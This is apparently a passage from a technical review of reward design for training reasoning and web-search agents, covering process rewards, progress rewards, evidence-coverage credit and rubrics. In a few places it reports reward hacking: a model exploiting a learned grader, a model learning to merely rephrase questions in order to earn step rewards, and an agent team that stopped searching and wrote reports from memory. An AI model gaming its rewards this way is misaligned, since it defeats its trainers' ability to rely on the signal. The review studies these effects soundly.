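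Because shaping leaves the best strategy unchanged, it can't fix a weak incentive to investigate. An agent that does best by stopping after eight checks still does best by stopping there. Shaping can only help the agent learn, and it doesn't do that if the trainer adds the bonuses to each rollout's score under GRPO. All the rollouts in a group get the same total bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it and tied groups remain tied. The trainer has to credit each bonus to the step that earned it.

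A natural choice of potential is the chance of reaching the right answer from the current situation. The bonus for a step is then the change in that chance, which is a step-level advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that a trainer can reward these changes, calculated for any strategy, without changing which strategy is best. But some popular methods reward the chance itself, called a Q-value, and this can favour the wrong strategy.

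For example, an agent might start with a 60% chance of reaching the right answer. It can skim the paper and answer, or download the data and analyse it. It usually mishandles data, so downloading the data lowers its chances, and they recover only if it then analyses the data properly.

| | Skim, then answer | Download, then analyse properly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer after the first step | 80% | 40% |
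| Chance of a right answer after the second step | 80% | 95% |
| Total reward if each step earns the chance itself | 1.60 | 1.35 |
| Total reward if each step earns the change in the chance | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Rewarding each step by the chance of a correct final answer favours skimming, although a proper analysis is right more often. Rewarding each step by how much it changes that chance favours the analysis, by the 15 percentage points that separate the two strategies' accuracy. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which rewarding Q-values leads to a strategy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward.

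### Two early experiments that seemed to disagree

These ideas have been tested mostly in mathematics, because a program can check the answer and a person can check each line. In the 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues, the process-trained and outcome-trained models gave wrong answers at similar rates, but neither was graded on its individual steps. The process-trained model imitated human solutions, while the outcome-trained model generated 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate those that reached the right answer.

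Uesato and colleagues also tested graded steps by having people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. They used these marks to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, and trained an outcome reward model only on whether the final answers were right. When each model picked the best of 96 solutions, the final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the process model and 14.8% with the outcome model. Further training against the reward models gave error rates of 12.9% with the process model and 12.7% with the outcome model.

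The outcome reward model had largely learned to judge steps, although it was trained on final-answer labels. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. Faulty reasoning can easily lead to the right answer about whether a paper is flawed, so final answers there probably provide much less information about the steps.

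Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for process supervision. The OpenAI team collected 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a much harder dataset. Choosing among many solutions from a fixed model, their process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than an outcome reward model did. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

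The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used their large process reward model in place of human graders and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- Labels for each step up to the first mistake worked best, whatever the amount of data.
- A single label for the whole solution, which counted a right answer as wrong if the reasoning was faulty, came second.
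- A plain check of the final answer came last.

Lucky answers, which are correct despite faulty reasoning, explain the gap between the second and third methods. The gap between the first and second comes from knowing where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues explain that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so a model learns little from being told only that another one is wrong.

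"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes its apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues mainly to the amount of step labelling. It used 75,000 labelled solutions, while they used 1,560. In its own data, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is close to the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. Its problems were also harder than theirs.

But the two papers also measured different things. Uesato and colleagues mainly compared models that solve problems, while Lightman and colleagues compared models that grade solutions and deliberately did not train the solver. A grader that can pick the best of many existing solutions may still be a poor source of rewards, because a model trained on those rewards can learn to write steps that the grader wrongly approves. The result from Lightman and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that step labels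 produce better graders, but only indirect evidence that they would produce better solvers.

### Rewarding progress

Researchers then replaced human labels with automatic ones. To label a step, a program has a model complete the solution many times from that point and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) noted that reinforcement learning with such labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. They proposed rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success, as in the shaping example, rather than for the chance itself.

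Setlur and colleagues also found that it matters which model's chance of success the trainer measures. If it is the model being trained, the updates are the same as with an outcome reward alone, because the standard algorithm already estimates how much each step helps that model. The researchers therefore use a second model, called a prover, to complete the solutions.

No step seems to help if the prover is so weak that it fails, or so strong that it succeeds, whichever step it starts from. When a model in training was rewarded for each step according to a strong prover's chance of success, it learned only to rephrase the question, because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

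One simple prover is the original model given several attempts, with only the best one counted. If a step raises the original model's chance of success from 5% to 10%, it raises the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds from 19% to 34%, a larger increase that is much easier to detect. With 32 attempts, a step that raises the original model's chance from 30% to 60% makes almost no difference, because the prover is nearly certain to succeed either way.

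Setlur and colleagues trained two versions of Google's Gemma model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on problems from MATH. Adding progress rewards to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% and made the models learn about six times as fast. The smaller model was the better prover for both models. Progress rewards can reinforce the good steps in a failed solution, where an outcome reward alone would penalise every step equally. In the opening example with five failed rollouts, the agent that downloaded the data and found the miscoded variable would earn credit for that, as long as the prover could sometimes reach the correct answer from there.

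The outcome reward also seems to have narrowed the range of solutions that the smaller model tried. Given 64 or more attempts at a problem, the outcome-trained model was less likely to solve it than the same model before reinforcement learning. Training with progress rewards didn't cause this decline.

However, the prover has to complete many partial solutions, and the trainer needs to know the right answers to count its successes. Each completion is a page of text for a mathematics problem, but it could be an entire search session for a research agent.

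### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and abandoned them for three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model in training inevitably exploits a learned grader, and retraining the grader takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek did find process reward models useful for choosing among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had. It also cautions that its failure doesn't show that the approach can't work.

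R1-Zero also needed them less than many models would. If it had started with a 15.6% success rate on every training question, as it did on AIME, about 93% of its groups of 16 rollouts would have contained at least one success, compared with only 15% at a starting rate of 1%.

DeepSeek concludes from its early failures with smaller models that this kind of training only works if the model is large enough. But its 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after this training, compared with 7.9% for a version without it. Size may therefore matter less than how often the model succeeds at the start of training.

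### Process rewards in 2026

Training for mathematical reasoning still mostly relies on outcome rewards, and recent work tends to add process rewards as a supplement. *VeriGate* (2026) proposes using step scores only when every rollout in a group fails, and ordinary GRPO otherwise. With eight rollouts per group, all of them fail in about 66% of groups at a success rate of 5%, but in only 0.4% at a success rate of 50%. Step scores therefore have the most influence on the hardest questions, and less as the model improves.

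*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested this approach on 8,000 training problems and six mathematics benchmarks. The paper's own process reward model raised average accuracy by 2.1% over an existing one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and was the only one in the comparison that did substantially better than plain GRPO. So the step scores have to be good, not just provide some signal for the failed groups. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step rewards can also make training less stable and produce long, unnecessary reasoning unless the trainer adds some overall limit.

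Other researchers are looking for more reliable sources of step grades. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check the steps, arguing that a learned grader brings back the weaknesses that automatic answer checking had removed. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses them to train a grader that reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. This extends process supervision to problems where the answer is a proof rather than a number.

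A research agent's steps are harder to grade this way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that in agent tasks it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so trainers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. An algebra error is wrong whatever follows, but searching for a dataset that turns out not to exist may have been sensible.

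## What happens to search when agents are trained on the final answer alone?

It is hard to judge whether a single search was good, so many developers don't grade searches. They reward the agent for a correct answer and leave it to learn how to find one. Some agents trained this way began searching more. Others searched badly, and one team of agents stopped searching altogether.

### Agents that learned to search

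*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions. The models could query a copy of Wikipedia, and each query returned three passages. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The number of actions was capped, but there was no penalty for searching, and the models were told they could search as often as they wanted.

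On seven sets of questions, the best 7B agent answered 43.1% correctly on average. The same model trained in a similar way without a search tool got 27.6%, and a model that retrieved passages once before answering got 30.4%. Over the first 100 training steps, the agent's responses shortened as it learned to leave out filler. They then grew longer because it searched more often, and its reward rose substantially.

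*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in an agent that searched the live web. The reward measured how many words the answer shared with the reference answer, with a penalty for breaking the required format. During training this score rose from 0.375 to about 0.55, and the agent used its tools more on both easy and hard questions. On questions that required four linked facts, tool use was still rising after 34 training steps. In one example the agent found the right answer with its first tool call and then made further calls to confirm it, although the reward gave no credit for checking.

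Zheng and colleagues chose their training questions so that searching would help. They had the untrained model answer each question ten times without searching, and dropped the question if any attempt contained the right answer. An agent trained on questions it could already answer from memory might have learned to search less.

Both papers graph the increase in searching but don't give numbers. In one of the few exact counts, however, the forecasting agent in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained on an outcome reward, searched about 40% less after training, partly because it repeated itself less. An outcome reward can therefore increase or decrease the number of searches, depending on how many the agent wasted before training.

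Other developers have used similar methods. *ReSearch* (2025) trained its agent with GRPO, without examples of good reasoning to imitate. *LiteResearcher* (2026) argues that the noise and instability of the live web are the main bottleneck in training research agents, and trains its agent in a virtual world built to resemble the web. Companies with larger agents publish less. According to Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged using reinforcement learning for its Deep Research agent but has not disclosed the details. Most of the evidence about rewards therefore comes from small models.

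Details of the training code can matter more than the reward. A rollout contains the model's own text and the passages that the search tool returned. Jin and colleagues excluded those passages from the training updates. When they included them, the 7B agent's average accuracy was 34.3% instead of 43.1%.

### A team that stopped searching

In *MultiAgent-OPD*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents in which a leader divides the question into subtasks, searchers look things up and write reports, and an answerer gives the final answer. A single Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters plays every role. In the proposed method, a separately trained teacher model scores each word the searchers write. Sun and colleagues also trained a comparison version in which the searchers' reward depended only on the final answer. They tested this version on the same 1,000 questions throughout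 training.

| Training step | Runs without any search | Runs that gave a final answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 64.8% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 78.8% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% |
| 400 | 100% | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.5% | 19.2% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the team stopped searching completely. It made no searches in 20,000 later test runs. In 99.5% of those runs, the leader still assigned subtasks and the searchers still wrote reports, which can only have come from the model's memory. Average accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 28.6% for the same team before training.

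The table suggests one way this could have happened. At step 300, half of the runs ended without an answer and scored zero, perhaps because they reached the limit of 12 steps. The runs that did answer were right about 52% of the time. A run that guesses without searching is right much less often than that, but it nearly always finishes. Suppose a searching run is right 26% of the time overall and a guessing run 22%, roughly as in the table. If the two are independent, the searching run scores higher in about 20% of comparisons and the guessing run in about 16%. Almost as many updates would discourage searching as encourage it, so chance could lead training to favor guessing. Once no run searches, training can no longer compare searching with guessing, so the team is unlikely to start searching again.

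Guessing may also have worked better in training than in this test, because in training the answerer gave five candidate answers and the team counted as right if any of them matched. If that made guessing the better strategy, the collapse was partly a problem with incentives and not only with learning.

Several other features of the set-up could have contributed. All the roles share one set of weights, so an update to the answerer also changes the searchers. Sun and colleagues trained another version in which the searchers received no updates of their own, and it averaged 29.8%, slightly more than the untrained team, so shared weights alone probably didn't stop the searching. Credit assignment was also poor, because every searcher in a run received the same credit whether or not the leader passed its report to the answerer.

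A tenth of the leader's reward depended on how many steps included a search, up to six, so the reward wasn't based purely on the outcome. Searching collapsed despite this bonus, which went to the leader and not to the searchers who wrote the queries. When no run in a group searched, the bonus was zero for all of them and had no effect on training.

A simpler team, with one searcher and one answerer, kept searching. Nine tenths of the searcher's reward depended on the answer. The rest was a bonus, which the searcher received in full if it wrote its report after at least two searches and in half if it wrote it after one. The team made 2.86 searches per question on average, and training raised its accuracy from 25.1% to 36.1%. In this team, the bonus went directly to the searcher, and every report went straight to the answerer. Either difference could explain why the team kept searching.

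Sun and colleagues say that their results don't show how much each training choice contributed. Their error ranges also leave out variation between training runs, so a second run might have gone differently. The collapse is good evidence that an outcome reward can fail to keep a complicated team of agents searching, but weak evidence about single agents, which kept searching under the same kind of reward in *Search-R1*.

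### Searching badly under an outcome reward

An agent can also keep searching but do it badly. In *Beyond Outcome Reward* (not the similarly titled paper by Huang and colleagues), Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained agents much as Jin and colleagues had, using GRPO and a reward for exact matches. They then checked the runs for three faults: not searching at all, repeating an identical query, and sending an empty or malformed query. In the 3B agent, 23.4% of runs had at least one fault. The retrieved text contained the right answer in 43% of the faulty runs and 64% of the others.

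Part of that gap exists by definition, because a run without a search retrieves nothing. Hard questions may also cause both the faults and the failures. The faults account for only some of the poor results, since about two thirds of the 3B agent's runs that failed to retrieve the answer had none of them, as did about 80% of the 7B agent's. Wang and colleagues counted the faults after training, so the 23.4% doesn't show whether the outcome reward produced them or just failed to remove them.

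Their remedy is to train in two stages. In the first, the reward is 1 if the right answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, whatever the agent answers. In the second, the reward depends only on the final answer. The table shows the results for the 3B agent.

| Training | Runs with a fault | Right answer in the retrieved text | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
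| After the first stage | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| After the second stage | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

The share of faulty runs halved during the second stage, when only the final answer earned a reward. So an outcome reward can improve an agent's searching if the agent already searches fairly well. Both agents finished training on the same reward, but the one that had practised searching first did better. This suggests that the outcome-trained agent's problem was mostly with learning rather than incentives.

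The first stage has to be short. After about 50 training steps, the agent's final answers suddenly became much worse, even though its searches kept getting better at retrieving the right answer. If the second stage began after that point, the agent took much longer to recover and its training was less stable. Combining the two rewards from the start gave an average accuracy of 35.0% across seven datasets, compared with 36.3% for the two stages and 33.6% for the outcome reward alone.

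These differences are modest. About 60% of the 3B agent's overall gain comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but counts as much in the average as the far larger datasets. With the 7B model, the two-stage method raised average accuracy from 39.6% to 41.8%. But Jin and colleagues had already reached 43.1% on the same seven datasets with an outcome reward alone. They started from the base model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and used an older algorithm, PPO. PPO trains a second model, a critic, to predict the reward partway through a rollout, which Lin and colleagues explain gives feedback on each token. With the instruction-tuned 7B model, however, PPO reached 38.5%, against 39.6% for GRPO.

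Sun and colleagues later compared these methods on a single newer model, Qwen3-4B. The method from *Search-R1* averaged 33.4% and the two-stage method 37.0%, with Bamboogle again accounting for about 60% of the difference. A third method, Tree-GRPO, reached 37.4% using only outcome rewards. Its rollouts branch from shared earlier steps, so the trainer can work out credit for individual steps from the final answers. Sun and colleagues give no error ranges, so the 0.4-point difference between Tree-GRPO and the two-stage method means little. Still, better credit assignment seems to have helped about as much as a separate reward for retrieval. This fits Jia and colleagues' argument that weak algorithms may explain much of the apparent advantage of step rewards.

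### Stopping early and committing early

Other researchers have studied what leads finished models to stop searching. Developers train these models with many methods and rarely publish the rewards, so these studies can't isolate the effect of an outcome reward, but they show whether the problem persists in much stronger agents.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop in simulated online marketplaces, where each request has one best product. In the five hardest tasks, the agent has to find it among 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, using filters and sorting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, set to high reasoning effort, bought the right product in 90% of runs in a neutral marketplace. When the marketplace promoted other products through sponsored slots, favourable rankings and other techniques, the model failed in all 50 runs. Each time, it stopped on the first page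 and bought a product that met the basic requirements but wasn't the best.

The model could do the task, and no run came near the limit of 250 steps. The model seems to have treated what it had seen as enough. A review of 200 runs from various models found that agents often wrote that they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product.

Instructions to search widely and check before buying raised the success rate on the hardest tasks only to 13.3%. It rose to 80% with software that made the model write down the user's criteria first and offered it a tool for checking its decision. To use the tool, the model had to justify, from evidence it had seen, that its search was complete. With the tool alone, the success rate was 66.7%. Each figure comes from 15 runs, but the differences are large. The structure of the work mattered more than the number of steps. In a similar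 test on easier tasks with a smaller model, the instructions nearly doubled the number of steps, to almost as many as with the software, but raised the success rate much less than the software did.

An agent would learn to stop at the first acceptable product if any acceptable answer earned the full reward in training. That could be what happened here, but *CAVEAT* doesn't compare models trained on different rewards.

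An agent can also settle on one line of search too soon. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs on several benchmarks, including BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Human experts and the model GPT-4.1 labelled each failure by the earliest stage at which the agent could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures began during exploration, when the agent followed one lead before comparing it with others. Its later searches tended to reinforce that choice. On GAIA, another benchmark, only about 6% of failures began this way, and more occurred when the agent put its evidence together.

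Zhou and colleagues also measured how often an agent used its queries to investigate a specific candidate and how often it changed direction. On BrowseComp, agents that did a lot of both succeeded most often. Those that investigated specific candidates but seldom changed direction succeeded 25% of the time, and those that often changed direction without a specific candidate in mind succeeded 26% of the time.

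The flaw-finding agent would be doing the equivalent if it suspected the statistics from the start and reran them in ten different ways without looking at how the authors coded the data. In Li and Libgober's model, all ten checks would count as effort if each could turn up something, but after the first few, the rest would probably be wasted.

### Is more search better?

Among the six agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared, the one that searched most was the least accurate. Accuracy closely followed the share of relevant documents an agent found, but was almost unrelated to the amount of text it had accumulated by the end, with a correlation of 0.16. In a smaller test on the open web, with four agents and 200 questions, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tool calls was 0.12. Correlations across four or six agents are rough, but neither suggests that extra searching helps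 much, which gives a trainer little reason to reward searching in itself.

Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches turned up no new relevant document. About half of what the agents found in their first 25 searches came from the first five. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones. In roughly half or more of these failed runs, the agent never found a document that contained the answer.

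Agents stop searching when they find the answer and keep looking when they don't, so long searches would go with wrong answers even if every extra search helped a little. To control for difficulty, Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared agents on the same question. When some agents were right and others wrong, the successful ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. The researchers still interpret long searches mainly as a symptom of failure rather than a cause.

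Their estimate of how many correct answers a search limit would lose is more informative. In between 8% and 14% of the runs that ended in a correct answer, the agent found its first key document only after the 20th search, so a limit of 20 would probably have lost at least that share of correct answers. With a limit of 40, the loss falls to between 0.2% and 3%. Late searches are therefore occasionally useful, and a trainer who sets a tight limit gives up some correct answers to save a lot of searching.

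More searching can also help if the agent starts afresh. Zhou and colleagues tested the model Qwen3.5-122B on a small set of BrowseComp questions. One run per question got 46.7% right, and a majority vote over five independent runs got 56.7%. Their method, which explores up to five hypotheses separately and then compares the evidence, got 60.0% with about 29% fewer tool calls than the vote. Judging by the scores, the set had only about 60 questions, so their method could have beaten the vote by just two answers. But both did much better than a single run, probably because one bad early choice couldn't determine the whole search.

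The teams that Sun and colleagues trained show how much depends on searching at all.

| Team | Searches per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, searchers and answerer, searchers rewarded on the final answer | 0 | 17.8% |
| One searcher and one answerer | 2.86 | 36.1% |
| Leader, searchers and answerer, with a model judging the reports | 4.45 | 34.6% |
| Leader, searchers and answerer, with a teacher scoring the searchers | 5.39 | 38.7% |

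The team that made no searches did far worse than the others. Among the three that did search, the number of searches had little relation to accuracy, though the teams also differ in their structure and training.

Some errors have nothing to do with the amount of searching. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that in 52% of the questions Kimi K2.6 got wrong, it had already retrieved a document containing the answer. For the other five agents, the figure was between 36% and 48%. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the relevant documents directly, it still got 12.5% of the questions wrong. An agent that already has the right document needs to read it more carefully or check its conclusion, and a bonus for further searches wouldn't encourage either. In this group of agents, a bonus for each search would have rewarded the least accurate agent most, and failed runs more than successful ones.

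## Do rewards for finding evidence lead to better investigation?

A trainer can reward an agent for the evidence it finds rather than for every search. These rewards have made small models a few points more accurate, apparently because the agents learned to write better queries. However, the benefit depends heavily on how the training algorithm uses the reward, and one early experiment found almost none.

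Huang and colleagues ran the most informative test, because they changed only the reward. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in 13 ways on the same 14,000 questions, which they built by linking facts from Wikipedia. More than half the questions required three or four steps. They tested each version on 3,197 questions from seven public benchmarks.

### Crediting the rollout or the search

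The main signal was evidence coverage, the share of a question's sub-questions whose passages the agent has retrieved. After each search, a program works out how far coverage has risen above its previous highest value. Huang and colleagues used these gains in two ways. One adds them to the reward for the whole rollout:

reward = answer score + 0.25 × final coverage

The bonus is small enough that a perfect answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one.

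The other way leaves the reward alone and gives the credit to the search query that found the evidence:

advantage of a query = advantage of its rollout + 0.5 × (its coverage gain compared with the group's)

The program compares each search with the other rollouts' searches at the same step and measures the difference in standard deviations. It also adjusts for query length. In the opening example, all five rollouts failed, so each has an advantage of zero under an outcome reward, even though one of them downloaded the data. If the data counted as needed evidence, the request for it would get about +0.9, and the other rollouts' searches at that step would get about −0.2 each.

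The table shows the average F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The model trained on the outcome reward alone scored 51.25.

| What earns credit | Bonus for the whole rollout | Credit for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage, but a fact counts only once the agent has found the facts it depends on | 52.82 | 52.96 |
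| The right answer appears in the retrieved text | 52.66 | 53.51 |

All six versions beat the outcome reward. For each of the three signals, crediting the search worked better than crediting the rollout. The best version gained 4.81 points on questions that need several facts and 1.23 points on simpler ones.

The smaller differences in the table may mean little. Huang and colleagues give one score for each version, without error ranges, and they used these benchmarks while developing the method. The two kinds of coverage differed at some point in only 310 of the 7,680 training rollouts checked, yet the final scores differ by 1.38 points when the credit goes to the search. Either a few credits matter a great deal, or chance differences between training runs can move the score by more than a point.

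### Shuffled credit and tied groups

Huang and colleagues tested credit assignment more directly by keeping the amount of credit the same but shuffling it among rollouts of the same question, so that a query might get credit for a passage that a different rollout had found. With coverage credit, the score fell from 54.34 to 52.22. With credit for retrieving the right answer, it fell from 53.51 to 50.39, which is below the score with the outcome reward. The agent therefore learns more when the extra credit goes to the query that found the evidence.

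Coverage credit helped more when the five rollouts earned different answer scores than when they all earned the same score. Giving the credit only in groups with different scores produced an average of 54.02, about 90% of the full gain. Giving it only in tied groups produced an average of 52.07, about a quarter of the full gain, although the credit might be expected to help most there because an outcome reward gives the model no learning signal when scores are tied.

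One reason is that rollouts with tied answers often tie on evidence too. In a sample of 332 tied groups, coverage that accounts for dependencies distinguished between the rollouts in only 63. The other reason is that a group whose rollouts have different scores still has a credit assignment problem. Both restrictions also reduced the total credit, so the comparison doesn't show how much each kind of group contributes.

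### Better searches or more searches?

Huang and colleagues compared the outcome-trained agent with the best coverage-trained agent on 1,200 held-out questions. Average coverage was 27.51% for the outcome-trained agent and 31.97% for the coverage-trained agent, although they ran nearly the same number of searches per question (2.45 and 2.55). The outcome-trained agent gained about 11 points of coverage per search, so an extra tenth of a search would add only about one point. Most of the 4.5-point difference therefore came from better searches.

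*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) gives an example of how much a query's wording can matter. An agent that searched for Kevin McCarthy's birthdate got the American politician, while one that included the word "actor" got the film star it was looking for. Both made one search, so counting searches can't distinguish them. The paper's reward instead checks whether a query returns mostly documents the agent has already seen, and a small model judges whether the query was necessary and got the expected information.

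Huang and colleagues limited each run to four turns, enough for three searches and an answer, so their experiment couldn't have shown a large increase in effort. It is good evidence that coverage credit improves queries, but it provides little evidence on whether the credit would keep an agent working through a long investigation.

The coverage-trained agent still retrieved none of the needed evidence on 551 of the 1,200 questions and all of it on only 167. The other agent retrieved none on 616 and all on 142. When the two agents had found the same amount of evidence, they answered about equally well, so the reward seems to have taught the model to find more evidence but not to use it better.

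Coverage can also rise after the agent has found the answer. In one example, both agents had to name the institution where a historian taught. The coverage-trained agent found the answer in its first search, then retrieved another passage that confirmed it, which raised its coverage from 0.5 to 1. The other agent also answered correctly, but it needed three searches and never found the second passage. An outcome reward gives no credit for that confirmation, though it could be valuable for a research agent.

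### Why an earlier experiment found little benefit

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *Search-R1*, tested a simpler retrieval reward. The agent earned an extra 0.1 when its answer was wrong but the right one appeared somewhere in the text it had retrieved. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers across seven benchmarks.

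| Model and training algorithm | Without the retrieval reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 43.4% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 42.0% | 41.0% |

Larger bonuses made the results worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward was already enough to teach good queries, since finding the right passage usually leads to a correct answer.

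Jin and colleagues' training setup differs from coverage credit in three ways that could explain the results. First, the bonus goes to the whole rollout, and Huang and colleagues also found smaller gains when they assigned credit this way. Second, the bonus depends on finding the final answer, so an agent that completes the first two steps of a three-step question earns nothing extra. Third, most of the training questions need only one or two facts, which leaves fewer intermediate steps to reward.

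The bonus also applies only to wrong answers, so it doesn't distinguish good searches from poor ones among rollouts that answered correctly. With the settings for the 7B model, a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.4, a wrong answer with the right one in the retrieved text earned 0.5, and a right answer earned 1. Once the agent had found the right passage, reading it correctly therefore added 0.5 to the reward, compared with 0.6 without the bonus.

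One version that Huang and colleagues trained is a fairly close match. It added a bonus to the whole rollout for retrieving the right answer, whether or not the agent then gave that answer, and F1 rose by 1.41 points. That is still a small gain, and the model, training questions and search corpus were different. The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because both found that a single bonus for the whole rollout has at most a modest effect. Only Huang and colleagues tried crediting the search itself.

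Jin and colleagues also found two changes that mattered more than their retrieval reward. The first was a reward for using the correct format, without which the agent can't call the search tool. It raised the 3B model's average under PPO from 30.3% to 38.9%, and mostly helped models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. The second was a better search engine. Replacing approximate search with exact search, while keeping the same underlying method, raised the 7B agent's average from 37.9% to 43.0%. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped searching, which is what an outcome reward should encourage.

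### Rewarding progress towards an answer

Coverage requires someone to know beforehand which passages matter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, avoid this by asking the model for a trial answer after every search and scoring it against the known truth:

reward for a search = 0.5 × (score of the trial answer after it − score of the trial answer before it)

A search earns a positive reward if it makes the question easier to answer and a negative reward if it misleads the model. The trial answers also serve as training examples, so the model gets better at answering from partial evidence as it learns to search.

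With Qwen2.5-7B, this method reached an average F1 of 50.02 across five benchmarks, compared with 45.94 for the best competing system. But much of that lead did not come from the reward for progress. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed and got these results on three of the benchmarks.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 58.42 | 58.00 | 28.79 |
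| Reward for progress, no training on trial answers | 57.16 | 57.81 | 27.46 |
| Training on trial answers, no reward for progress | 58.80 | 58.64 | 27.62 |
| Both | 60.62 | 59.69 | 30.73 |

The full method beats the outcome reward by about two points on average. Neither part helps much alone, and rewarding progress without training the model on the trial answers does slight harm. Using a stronger model to write the trial answers didn't fix this. Scores were lower than with the outcome reward in 12 of 15 comparisons when the current agent or one of four fixed models, including GPT-4o, wrote them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the evaluator has to adapt as the agent changes how it searches.

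This kind of reward has a weakness on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a paper is sound, and the flaw-finding agent's trial answer is "sound" from the start. Its checks can't improve the score, so they earn nothing, however much they strengthen the case. The trainer could instead score the agent's probability that the paper is sound. If a check raises that probability from 80% to 92%, the Brier score rises from 0.960 to 0.994, and the check earns a small reward.

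### Rubrics for searching well

*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model compare how successful and unsuccessful rollouts of the same question searched, and write down the differences as criteria. A program keeps a criterion only if rollouts differ on it and those that do better on it tend to give better answers. The model then merges the remaining criteria into general ones that apply to any question, and the program drops these when they stop being useful. Two of the most heavily used criteria are whether a query names the right entity and attribute, and whether the search stops once there is enough evidence.

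At each training step, a judge compares pairs of rollouts on two criteria:

reward = answer F1 + 0.1 × (rubric score − group's average rubric score)

The program shrinks negative adjustments, so the penalty for searching worse than average is smaller than the bonus for searching better. Liu and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. When a language model judged the answers, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points higher, respectively, than with ordinary GRPO. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 1.5 to 2.0 points. The judge was the same model that had scored the rollouts during training, but the pattern was the same with a different judge.

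Reusing the criteria seems to matter. Accuracy was 1.0 to 2.7 points lower when the researchers discarded them after a single question. Another version used a new checklist for each question, based on its reference answer, and the 14B model scored 4.1 points lower than with ordinary GRPO.

The rubric also broke ties in 32% to 42% of the groups with identical answer rewards, which made up 41% to 48% of all groups. It worked best when every rollout in a group was wrong. Liu and colleagues present tie-breaking as a major advantage of the method, and it may partly explain the gains. But they didn't test what happens when the rubric applies only to tied groups. When Huang and colleagues ran that test on evidence credit, most of the benefit came from groups that weren't tied.

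### Bonuses that require a right answer

Some trainers pay a process reward only when the final answer is right or partly right, which is called gating. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, use it for agents that search large images by zooming in on parts of them. They recorded how people moved the mouse and zoomed while answering 1,104 such questions. A judge model compares each of the agent's searches with the human one and scores it on five criteria, such as whether the agent saw enough evidence for its answer. The reward is:

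reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × process score

The gated reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks to 44.26%, compared with 33.98% with an outcome reward. The outcome-trained model was a weak baseline, since it did worse than the original model answering in one pass without zooming (40.07%). The gains were smaller with three other models, but the gated reward beat the outcome reward on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues also found that outcome training made answers to the hardest questions more accurate, but their judge rated the searches behind the correct answers as worse than before.

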